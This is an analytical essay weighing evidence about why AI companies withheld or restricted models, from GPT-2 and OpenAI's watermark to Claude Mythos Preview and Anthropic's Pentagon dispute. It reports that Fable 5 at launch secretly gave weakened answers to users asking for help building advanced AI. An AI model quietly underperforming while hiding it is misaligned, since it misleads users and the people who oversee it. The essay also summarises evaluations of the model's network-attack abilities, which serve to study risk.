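OpenAI described its public discussion of the decision as part of the experiment, because it wanted researchers to debate when they should withhold their work. The day after the announcement, fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, joined the debate with *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). The post did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model, but set out the case for release because few people had argued it carefully. A company needs publicity both to start such a debate and to become famous for its caution,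 so the amount of publicity does little to distinguish the two aims.

OpenAI's decision to finish the planned stages is more useful evidence. By November other organisations had released larger models, so withholding GPT-2 was preventing less harm. If OpenAI had been motivated only by fear of harm, it would have had a reason to release GPT-2 as soon as those models appeared. It would also have had little reason to continue a careful process that reporters had already covered if it only wanted headlines. OpenAI said it wanted to give other developers a test case of a complete staged release, which suggests that it had come to care about the process itself or about being known for it.

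Suppose an investigator puts the chance that OpenAI would finish the stages at 0.8 if it wanted to establish a norm, and at 0.4 if it only wanted credit. The likelihood ratio is then 2, or about 3 decibels, which is far from decisive. OpenAI also gave up little by waiting, since the extra wait lasted a few months at most and it was not selling the model.

The documents best support the view that OpenAI chose to withhold GPT-2 for safety reasons, and that the people who made the decision also welcomed the attention. No earlier publishing rule required OpenAI to withhold the model, and by the summer it was following a plan it had made up along the way. But this assessment rests almost entirely on launch posts, the least trustworthy kind of document. A single private message from January 2019 about the expected press coverage could be better evidence of OpenAI's motives than everything it published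 about GPT-2 that year.

### The watermark that OpenAI kept to itself

Internal documents did leak about one later decision. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had built but not released a tool for identifying text written by ChatGPT. The tool, a watermark, slightly changes how ChatGPT selects tokens, the words and parts of words that make up its text, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Leadership Split Over In-House AI Watermarking Technology*. This leaves a pattern that readers don't notice but a detector can find. According to The Decoder (2024), OpenAI had discussed the project for about two years, and the tool had been ready for about one.

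In this case OpenAI was holding back a safeguard that teachers could have used to catch cheating. The internal documents included two surveys, and Willison (2024), in *4th August 2024*, picked out the Journal's account of them as the key to understanding the delay. In a worldwide survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people supported the idea of a detection tool by four to one. But in the other survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it watermarked its text, a figure also reported in The Independent's *OpenAI has built a system that can identify text made by ChatGPT*.

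OpenAI gave different reasons in public. After the Journal's report, OpenAI updated a blog post from May to explain that people could defeat the watermark by tampering with the text, for example by having another AI model reword it, as Search Engine Journal reported. OpenAI also worried that a watermark might stigmatise non-native speakers who use AI to write in English.

The user survey is believable because a company would rather not see such a document published. It shows that OpenAI had measured the commercial cost of the watermark before the tool was ready. It doesn't show that this cost decided whether to release the tool. The leadership was reportedly divided, so some executives may have cared most about losing customers and others about false accusations. The public reasons could well be true, but they are weak evidence of motive, because OpenAI published them after the leak and a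 company worried only about losing users would also have had good reason to publish them.

The technical objection is also compatible with the leaked figures, because a tool can catch nearly all careless users and still miss determined ones. Internal documents rated the watermark 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had produced enough text, and it survived simple paraphrasing. But OpenAI had released an imperfect detector before, in November 2019, when it had no paying ChatGPT users to lose. That detector caught about 95% of GPT-2's text, and OpenAI warned that this was not accurate enough to use alone and that publishing the detector would help people evade it.

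That comparison makes it less likely that OpenAI held back the watermark only because of its technical weakness, although the two tools had different uses. The 2019 detector was mainly for researchers, whereas a teacher might have used the watermark to accuse a student. OpenAI may well have had more than one reason that was sufficient on its own to delay the release. To find out, an investigator would need to know what OpenAI was planning before the survey results arrived. Minutes showing that executives approved a launch and then cancelled it after reading the results would be nearly conclusive evidence that the survey caused the delay.

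### What a trial brought out

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over such documents. In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI and Altman, claiming they had abandoned the company's charitable mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. The public could see much of the evidence because *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) required lawyers to publish each day's admitted exhibits by 3 p.m. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, an advisory jury sided with OpenAI after three weeks, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims.

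Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that the company had released ChatGPT without communicating with the board (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). The release came seven years after Altman's email to Musk about board consent. If Zilis is right, the email was a poor guide to OpenAI's later conduct. The launch doesn't prove that OpenAI broke a rule, because the rule in the email covered only technology that might endanger humanity, and OpenAI could reasonably have thought that a chatbot did not.

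Murati gave more damaging testimony in a recorded deposition, which Harrison Dupré (2026) describes in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip its review by an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no". Musk's lawyer made a similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023.

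If Murati's account is accurate, it suggests that the review had some force. Altman presumably expected it to cause delay or trouble, since he would otherwise have had little reason to invent an exemption. But if a chief executive can avoid the review by misquoting the lawyers, it does not bind the person whose compliance matters most.

Both witnesses had interests of their own. Zilis works for another of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. Murati now runs a competing AI company, although she wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023, which makes simple hostility a less likely explanation for her testimony. Musk owns a competitor too, and Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports OpenAI's position that he sued mainly to undermine it. All of this testimony came years after the events, so a 2023 message from the lawyers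 about the safety review would be stronger evidence than anyone's memory of a conversation.

Some of the testimony the jury heard was not evidence about the releases themselves. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, said a nonprofit board could not accept a chief executive releasing GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and lying about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. The Mendocino Voice reported that he was assuming Musk's lawyers would prove those facts. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on preparing for advanced AI at OpenAI, described the company's shift from research towards products and the closure of two safety teams in 2024. Her account makes it more plausible that commercial motives were growing stronger, but it doesn't show what decided any particular launch.

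The court also kept the case narrow. Before the trial, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) ruled that OpenAI's witnesses could mention negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware over the company's restructuring, but could not describe the details or the outcome. Wang (2026) reports in *Musk v. Altman live updates* that the judge also warned the lawyers not to get sidetracked by the dangers of AI. These limits are sensible in a dispute about a charity's purpose, but they exclude much of what an investigator would want to know about safety decisions.

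After two weeks of testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) identified no document that would settle the case, and the judge said the outcome would depend on whom the jurors believed. The testimony about ChatGPT and the skipped safety review concerned decisions to go ahead, so it is better evidence of weak rules than of why companies hold back. Musk's lawyers were looking for promises that OpenAI had broken, so they had no reason to show the jury a launch that OpenAI had postponed to keep a promise.

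## One case in detail: Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Anthropic's main stated reason for keeping Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 was the model's hacking ability. Competitors and commentators soon suggested other reasons, such as a shortage of servers, fear that rivals would copy the model, or a wish for attention before a share offering. Outsiders can test these explanations better than usual because a draft of the announcement leaked twelve days before the final version, and because nine weeks after the announcement Anthropic released a similar model on terms that can be compared with the original restrictions.

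### From internal use to general release

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February. Before that, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company spent 24 hours checking that the model would not damage its internal systems, the first time it had run such a check before launching a model internally. Neither publicity nor the cost of serving customers explains this check well, because the public didn't know about the model and no customer was waiting for it. But the check delayed the launch by only a day, and the systems at risk were Anthropic's own.

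On 26 March the public learned of the model by accident. Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could search them, according to *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026). One was a draft launch post, already laid out as a web page with a publication date. In it, Anthropic described the model as larger and more expensive than its Opus models, until then its most powerful. The company wrote that it wanted to act with "extra caution" and give organisations early access so that they could strengthen their software before a wave of AI-driven attacks. It also wrote that the model was expensive to run and not ready for general release. The Information quoted more of the passage on cost, where Anthropic called the model "very expensive" to serve and said it would have to become "much more efficient before any general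 release".

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, along with a limited-access programme. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The terms limited use to cybersecurity. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to groups that look after open-source software. Once the free usage ended, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

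Anthropic said it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available. It wanted to offer models of the same class widely one day, but to do that it needed safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model.

Access then widened quickly. On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it put Claude Fable 5, one of two forms of a new model, on general sale. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted that less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model at Mythos's level. The other form, Claude Mythos 5, lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview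 itself on general sale, so it kept to the literal wording of its April statement. Fortune (2026) reported that a US export control interrupted Fable 5's general release within days.

### What the footnote rules out

Anthropic says in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the decision. This is easy to believe because saying so was against the company's interest. Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic had assessed under its rewritten policy, and a company looking for credit could have presented the decision as proof that the policy worked.

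The rest of the assessment is consistent with the footnote. Under the policy, Anthropic considered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and the automation of research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It thought the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. Hacking was not on this list, and Anthropic assessed it separately. The policy did not require the decision of 7 April, so the decision was at most a discretionary safety judgment.

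From that day on, however, Anthropic had a public plan to develop safeguards before offering such models widely. If it waited until June because of that plan, the later weeks could count as commitment-driven. But the plan was a weak commitment. Anthropic wrote it after deciding to withhold the model, much as OpenAI devised its staged release of GPT-2 as it went. The plan also set no standard for how well the safeguards had to work, so Anthropic could decide for itself when it had done enough.

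### Whether the model was as dangerous as Anthropic thought

Anthropic's safety reason for treating Mythos Preview differently depended largely on the model being better at hacking than those already on sale, and outside testers found that it was. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the first results from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected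 one.

Within a month, Anthropic's caution looked less justified. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April, and the institute found that the model finished the same simulation in 2 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

That comparison used an early version of Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute later tested a newer version, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a wider gap, with 6 successes in 10 attempts for Mythos Preview and 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5. The newer version also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before.

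In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. It estimated that the version Anthropic gave its partners was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. In curl, a widely audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Anthropic had claimed a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws, but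 the public evidence firmly supports only the claim about exploiting them.

This half is enough to keep the safety explanation plausible, but it does not weaken the cost explanation. Anthropic had built a larger model, and larger models tend to be both more capable and more expensive to run. The same model could easily be both too dangerous and too expensive to sell widely, and outside tests of hacking ability cannot show which problem stopped the sale.

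### The shortage of servers

Anthropic had a capacity problem that spring. The Information reported that the company's annualised sales had more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of the year, and that its products had become less reliable because it could not add servers fast enough.

The passage on cost in the leaked draft is the best evidence that this problem affected the release. Anthropic wrote it before anyone had accused the company of hiding a shortage, and a company gains little by telling customers that its new product is too expensive to offer widely. Anthropic also made general release depend on lower costs.

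That condition is missing from the final announcement. On 7 April Anthropic published a price but no longer named serving cost as an obstacle to general release, and wrote instead that it needed better safeguards. The company may have changed its emphasis for an honest reason. It had used the model in the preceding weeks to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, and may have come to see the danger as more serious. Or somebody may have noticed that safety made a better explanation than cost. The draft's editing history, with dates and comments, would probably show which. In the system card, Anthropic attributed the decision "largely" to the model's hacking ability, which leaves open the possibility of another reason.

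Other testimony about the shortage is less useful. *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic* (Ghaffary) describes a memo that OpenAI sent to some of its investors in the week of the announcement. OpenAI said it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 and estimated that Anthropic had ended the year with 1.4. It also cited an analyst, Ben Thompson, who had suggested that limited computing power may have influenced the decision on Mythos. The memo is very weak evidence for that, because OpenAI was repeating an outsider's guess and, with Anthropic gaining ground on it, had reason to do so whether or not the guess was right.

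The Financial Times also had sources who cited capacity, and those sources deserve more weight than the memo if they knew about the decision directly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied the suggestion. His denial is as weak as OpenAI's memo, because admitting a shortage would have worried customers and investors. In early May, Lee (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that Anthropic's only stated motive was safety. If that summary is accurate, Anthropic claimed too much, because its own draft gave cost as a reason not to release the model generally.

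But a shortage alone would not explain the terms of Project Glasswing. A company short of servers needs to limit how much its customers use a model, but it has no reason to care what they use it for. Anthropic limited its partners to cybersecurity work, although a bank like JPMorganChase could presumably have found other uses for the most capable model available. Anthropic had also set a price for its partners, so it could have offered the model to everyone at that price and capped usage.

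The free usage is weaker evidence against a shortage than it seems. The $100 million of usage equaled about two days of Anthropic's sales at the rate The Information reported, and Anthropic calculated that figure using its own prices.

OpenAI's behaviour that spring is an imperfect comparison. It claimed to have more servers than Anthropic, and it released GPT-5.5 to the public just over two weeks after Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview, as one would expect if a shortage of servers explained Anthropic's decision. But GPT-5.5 was less capable than Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws, and OpenAI already had safeguards for it, which the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes as the company's strongest yet. In May OpenAI also introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version it limited to vetted defenders. So OpenAI restricted who could use its most permissive hacking tools even while it was boasting to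 investors about its computing power. Anthropic could have restricted Mythos Preview for the same reason, whether or not it was short of servers.

### Copying and publicity

Limited access could also have protected Anthropic from distillation, in which competitors train a model on the answers of a better one. But Anthropic's launch partners included Google, which makes the competing Gemini models. The terms of use allowed only security work and so would have forbidden distillation, but a company preoccupied with copying would still be unlikely to give a direct competitor early access. Google was also one of Anthropic's main suppliers of computing power, though, so leaving it out might have been awkward.

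Better evidence of this motive comes from June. Fable 5 passes requests that look like distillation to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. At launch, it also gave deliberately weakened answers to users who asked for help with building advanced AI, without telling them, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Developers were furious, and Fortune (2026) reported within two days of the launch that Anthropic was changing this policy. Fable 5 now refuses such requests openly or passes them to the weaker model.

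The newsletter objected that Anthropic was hindering potential competitors. Anthropic could also have had a safety reason, since it counts the automation of AI research among the risks it assesses. These limits came with a general release, so by June Anthropic evidently thought it could sell the model widely and still protect it. Fear of copying could have delayed the release if the defences against distillation were not ready in April, but Anthropic did not mention distillation when it explained its decision that month.

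Anthropic had a real incentive to hold the model back for publicity. Ghaffary reported in April that the company was considering going public, and by the time Fable 5 launched, Fortune was calling it a $965 billion company. News that its latest model was too powerful to sell could promote an AI company better than most advertisements. The leaked files also included plans for a retreat in the English countryside where European chief executives would try unreleased Claude capabilities. Nolan describes the event as part of Anthropic's effort to win large corporate customers, so the company knew that exclusive access could help it sell.

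The leak is unlikely to have been a stunt. The exposed files also included one about an employee's parental leave, and a company about to warn the world about cybersecurity had little to gain from failing to secure its own website.

The leak shows that Anthropic already planned to let defenders use the model first when the public had not yet taken any interest in it. That is only modest evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic wrote the draft for publication and could already have been thinking about headlines. The footnote is harder to explain as an attempt to win credit. Anthropic could also have impressed investors, and earned revenue, by selling the best model on the market to everyone. It probably welcomed the attention, but nothing in the record suggests that it would have released the model in April if nobody had been paying attention.

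### Why the June date cannot separate the motives

The March draft made a general release conditional on the model becoming cheaper to serve, while the final announcement in April made it conditional on better safeguards. An investigator might try to learn which condition mattered by checking which one had been met when Anthropic released a model of this class.

Both conditions had been met. According to Quartz (2026), Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview. A lower price doesn't prove that a model costs less to run, but Anthropic would probably not have cut its price so far, for a much larger group of customers, unless this one did. Anthropic introduced the safeguards in the same launch. Its computing capacity was also growing, from 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to a projected seven or eight in 2027, according to OpenAI's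 memo, and some of the increase presumably came online that spring. A company that had been waiting only for servers, or only for safeguards, would therefore have released the model at about this time.

Computing power still seems to have been scarce in June. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5 as a Mythos Class AI Model* (2026) reported that paying subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra charge only until 22 June, after which they needed usage credits. Anthropic was willing to release a model widely and ration it by price, which makes it somewhat less likely that scarcity alone had prevented a general release in April. This argument is weaker because Fable 5 cost twice as much as an Opus model, while Mythos Preview had cost five times as much, and Anthropic may have doubted that ordinary customers would pay that much.

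Anthropic presumably has records of when the cheaper model and its safeguards were each ready, and those dates would be more informative than the launch date. If the model was ready in mid-May and the launch was held for the safeguards, safety accounts for the last few weeks of the delay, but if the safeguards were ready first, cost does. Anthropic said in June that it had wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could, even if the safeguards blocked too much. That is consistent with the safeguards being ready last, but a company's launch-day statement is weak evidence of its motives.

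### What Fable 5 still blocks

How Anthropic handled hacking requests after the release is better evidence than the date. Fable 5 checks requests with classifiers, programs that detect possible misuse, and passes most risky questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that some legitimate security work would be diverted too.

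A shortage of servers doesn't explain this well. By June Anthropic was serving Fable 5 to the public, and a hacking question takes about as much computing power to answer as any other long question. Diverting requests to a smaller model saves some computing power, but not much, since Fortune (2026) reported that in early data at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5. If Anthropic had wanted to save computing power, it could have diverted easy questions instead of dangerous ones.

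Anthropic also does not seem to have been creating a premium product for security firms. Mythos 5, the version without the cybersecurity block, cost the same as Fable 5, and Anthropic offered it only to customers it trusted.

The distinction has lasted. In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In October Anthropic expanded its programme for security professionals, but still required them to apply and sorted them into three tiers of access. By then it had been selling models of this class to the public for much of the time since June, while restricting their most dangerous uses.

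So the concern about hacking was probably real, but this does not quite settle why Anthropic withheld the model in April. Even if cost had been its only real reason then, Anthropic had publicly called the model's hacking skills dangerous and would have looked foolish if it had released them without restrictions two months later. It may also have feared the legal or political consequences of an attack carried out with its product. And a concern strong enough to make a company block one kind of request may not be strong enough to make it withhold a whole model.

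The Bayesian method described earlier helps show how strongly the evidence supports each explanation. Suppose an investigator starts by considering three possibilities equally likely: only the danger would have been enough to prevent a general release in April, only the cost would have been, or either would have been. The investigator estimates the chance that the draft would include its passage on cost at 0.1 if only the danger was enough, and 0.6 in the other two cases. The investigator also estimates the chance that Anthropic would keep blocking hacking requests at 0.2 if only the cost was enough, and 0.9 in the other two cases.

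With these invented figures, the probability that either reason would have been enough by itself rises from 33% to 72%. The probability that only cost would have been enough ends at 16%, and the probability that only danger would have been enough ends at 12%. The investigator can therefore be 84% confident that the danger would have kept the model from general release, but only 12% confident that Anthropic would have released a harmless version of it in April. The calculation leaves out the possibility that both reasons were needed. Someone who thought Anthropic could easily have rationed the model by price would also give more weight to danger alone.

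The way Anthropic restricted the model looks like the result of a discretionary safety judgment, while the absence of a general release in April probably had more than one sufficient reason. If the model had been harmless but expensive, Anthropic might well have offered it to a few dozen customers at a high price. But it would have had little reason to choose organisations that maintain critical software, to forbid every use except security work, or to keep vetting security professionals in October.

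| Evidence | Explanation it favours | How much it helps |
|---|---|---|
| 24-hour check before internal use in February | Cyber risk, loosely | Little, because the check was cheap and protected Anthropic's own systems |
| "Extra caution" and early access for defenders in the leaked draft | Cyber risk | A little, because Anthropic wrote the draft for the public |
| Passage in the same draft making general release depend on lower costs | Serving cost | A lot, because it was unflattering and came before the dispute |
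| Footnote about the Responsible Scaling Policy | None, but it rules out the policy as the cause | A lot, because Anthropic gave up a chance to claim credit |
| Tests by the AI Security Institute and Epoch AI | Cyber risk | Some, but a larger model is also more expensive to serve |
| Limiting partners to cybersecurity work | Cyber risk | A fair amount, because a shortage gives no reason to restrict uses |
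| OpenAI's investor memo | Serving cost | Almost nothing, because OpenAI was an interested party repeating an analyst |
| Amodei's denial | Cyber risk | Almost nothing, because he would probably have denied a shortage anyway |
| Google's place among the launch partners | Any explanation except copying | Some, though Google was also a supplier |
| Fable 5's limits on distillation and AI development | Protection from copying | Some for June, little for April |
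| Possible share offering and previews for chief executives | Publicity | A little, because they show an incentive but not its effect |
| General release on 9 June | Cyber risk and serving cost equally | Nothing, because safeguards and lower prices arrived together |
| Continued limits on hacking requests through October | Cyber risk | A fair amount, although dropping them would have been embarrassing |

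## What restraint cost, and what it earned

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, it gave up sales that it may not have had the servers to deliver. Less than six weeks earlier, it had refused a demand from the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The military was already using Claude, and the government had threatened to punish the company. By November, investors valued Anthropic at about four times what they had in February, although the refusal had looked expensive enough to seem like proof that its principles were real. An investigator judging what such a sacrifice reveals has to work out what the company expected to lose and gain by it.

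### When a cost is informative

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence used job applicants to explain how a cost can convey information. Suppose some workers are worth 2 to an employer and others only 1, and employers can't tell them apart. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones 0.5, perhaps because they find studying easier. If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, less productive workers would spend 1.5 to gain 1, so they don't study. More productive workers spend 0.75 to gain 1, so they do. Employers can then identify the more productive workers by their education, even though in the model it teaches nothing useful. Any threshold between 1 and 2 has this effect, because everyone would study if it were below 1 and nobody would if it were above 2.

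Restraint can separate companies in a similar way. Any company that holds back loses something and may gain something, such as a reputation for caution. The net cost is the losses minus the gains. A committed company also puts a value on keeping its promise, which an uncommitted one does not. Restraint tells the two apart when

0 < net cost < value the committed company places on keeping its promise

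Suppose a delay would improve a company's reputation by $30 million, and a committed company would give up as much as $50 million to keep its word. If the delay loses $60 million in sales, the net cost is $30 million, which only the committed company will accept. If it loses only $20 million, both companies gain by waiting, and observers can't tell which one is committed. If it loses $100 million, neither company waits, and observers may wrongly conclude that the committed one never meant its promise.

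A positive net cost can show that a company cared about something besides profit, but it can't show whether the company held back because of a commitment or a discretionary safety judgment. Executives who fear harm would accept a loss to prevent it even if no rule required them to.

### Four ways to make a promise expensive

In October 2023, *Decoding Intentions*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied this theory to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions that would bring the sender political, reputational or monetary losses if it backed down. In Spence's model, by contrast, workers pay for their education whatever they do afterwards. The report covers both kinds of cost and distinguishes four mechanisms.

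A company ties its hands by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test its models. Keeping the promise may require very little of the company. The promise signals commitment only to the extent that its audience can notice a breach and is willing to punish it.

Sunk costs are money that a company spends at the start, for example on large testing facilities, and cannot recover whether or not it later keeps its word. Such spending is good evidence of commitment only if a company that did not intend to keep its word would gain nothing from it. Testing facilities also help companies make products that work, so a company might build them without that commitment.

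Installment costs are those a company will bear in the future. CSET's examples include ongoing verification of AI systems and accounting tools for the chips in data centres. A company can stop these measures at any time, so each time it continues them, it gives new evidence of its commitment. CSET classified Anthropic's 2022 delay of Claude as an installment cost.

A company pays reducible costs up front but can recover them over time, depending on what it does next. For example, a company that invests in models whose workings people can understand may recover some of the money through better products. The more it expects to recover, the less evidence its spending provides of commitment.

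CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional. A company that negotiates clumsily and loses a customer has borne a cost without intending to signal anything.

### Counting both sides

For AI companies, the net cost of restraint has several parts:

net cost = (forgone revenue + lost position + penalties) − (gains in reputation, recruitment and bargaining + costs avoided)

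A company that holds back may lose ground to competitors and not regain it, such as when a customer rebuilds its systems around another model. It may also face penalties such as fines and exclusion from contracts. But a reputation for caution may attract researchers, or help the company get better terms from a partner who believes it will walk away. The company also saves the computing power needed to serve a product and avoids the damage it would suffer if the product failed badly.

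Each of these amounts has to be what the company expected when it decided. Executives can't have been tempted by a windfall that nobody foresaw, and an unforeseen loss doesn't show that they were willing to bear it. Outsiders usually see only the results, so they have to reconstruct the expectations from what the executives knew at the time.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. Anthropic's usage policy for the Department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a human decision. Anthropic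 could neither enforce these limits technically nor see how the Department used the model.

In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would cut it off from the Department, its partners and every other agency, and designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

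Anthropic's chief executive refused two days later, writing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

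This looks more like restraint driven by commitment than the Mythos decision does, because Anthropic had put the limits in writing before the dispute and the Department wanted them removed. But Anthropic gave up most of its other written limits when the Department asked. The two it kept were the ones Amodei defended on their merits. His conviction about those uses probably mattered more than the existing policy against them.

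The private record also makes publicity an unlikely main motive. Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael had traded emails and draft contract language since 4 December, and in January Amodei explained his proposed safeguards at length. Someone who only wanted publicity for refusing would have had little reason to spend nearly three months looking for terms both sides could sign.

### What the company said it would lose

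The $200 million was a maximum spread over two years, and equalled about five days of sales at the $14 billion annual rate Anthropic reported that February. The threatened penalties could cost the company far more.

Anthropic sued on 9 March, and three executives gave sworn estimates of the damage, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Krishna Rao, the finance chief, estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from Department work alone were at risk. He wrote that the government's actions could reduce the year's revenue across the whole business by "multiple billions of dollars". Thiyagu Ramasamy, who ran public sector sales, expected to lose more than $150 million a year in existing and expected Department contracts.

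Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, said one partner had switched to a competing model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, costing Anthropic more than $100 million in expected revenue. Talks worth about $180 million with financial institutions had run into trouble. Another customer had paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology company had cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million. More than 100 business customers had written to Anthropic with concerns.

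These deals add up to about $300 million, and roughly two-thirds of that was stalled but not yet lost. The rest of Rao's estimate depended on how many other customers would be scared off. He adjusted for the chance that each customer would interpret the ban as broadly as possible, but nobody could check that guess in March.

Anthropic also had a reason to stress its losses, because a company asking a court to suspend a government order has to show that it will suffer harm that later payments can't repair. Four days before the lawsuit, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei had assured customers that the designation left the "vast majority" of them unaffected. Both he and Rao could have been right, since he was describing what the law permitted and Rao was estimating what nervous customers might do. Still, Anthropic chose its emphasis to suit its audience, first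 to reassure customers and then to convince judges that the harm was serious.

In an April order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), judges on the D.C. Circuit appeals court quoted Amodei's reassurance and wrote that the amount of financial harm was "not fully clear". They declined to suspend the designation, though they accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some losses it could never recover.

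Anthropic's loss of position is easier to confirm. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the ban. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the Department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. The Department had an interest in sounding independent of Anthropic, so that figure may be high, but even a smaller shift would be hard to reverse once staff had learned other systems.

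### What was the government punishing?

Two courts have since answered this differently. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. Like the Supreme Court in Doyle's case, she asked whether the government would have done the same without the speech, and found that officials had not shown that it would have. She struck down the designation before her and blocked the wider bans.

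Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and on 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by 2 votes to 1 (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority concluded that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Department considered essential, and rejected the claim that it was punishing the company for supporting AI regulation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably rehear it, because that court had reversed rulings favourable to the executive in three major cases since 2018.

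The disagreement matters for judging how much Anthropic lost, on balance, by refusing. If Lin is right, much of the punishment was for arguing in public, and Anthropic might have lost little more than the contract by refusing quietly. If the appeals court is right, the refusal was enough to get Anthropic excluded from military work. Both could be right, since they were reviewing different measures. But when Hegseth made his threat on 24 February, he tied it to the contract terms, so Anthropic had reason to expect serious losses from refusing even if Amodei said nothing more in public.

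### What came afterwards

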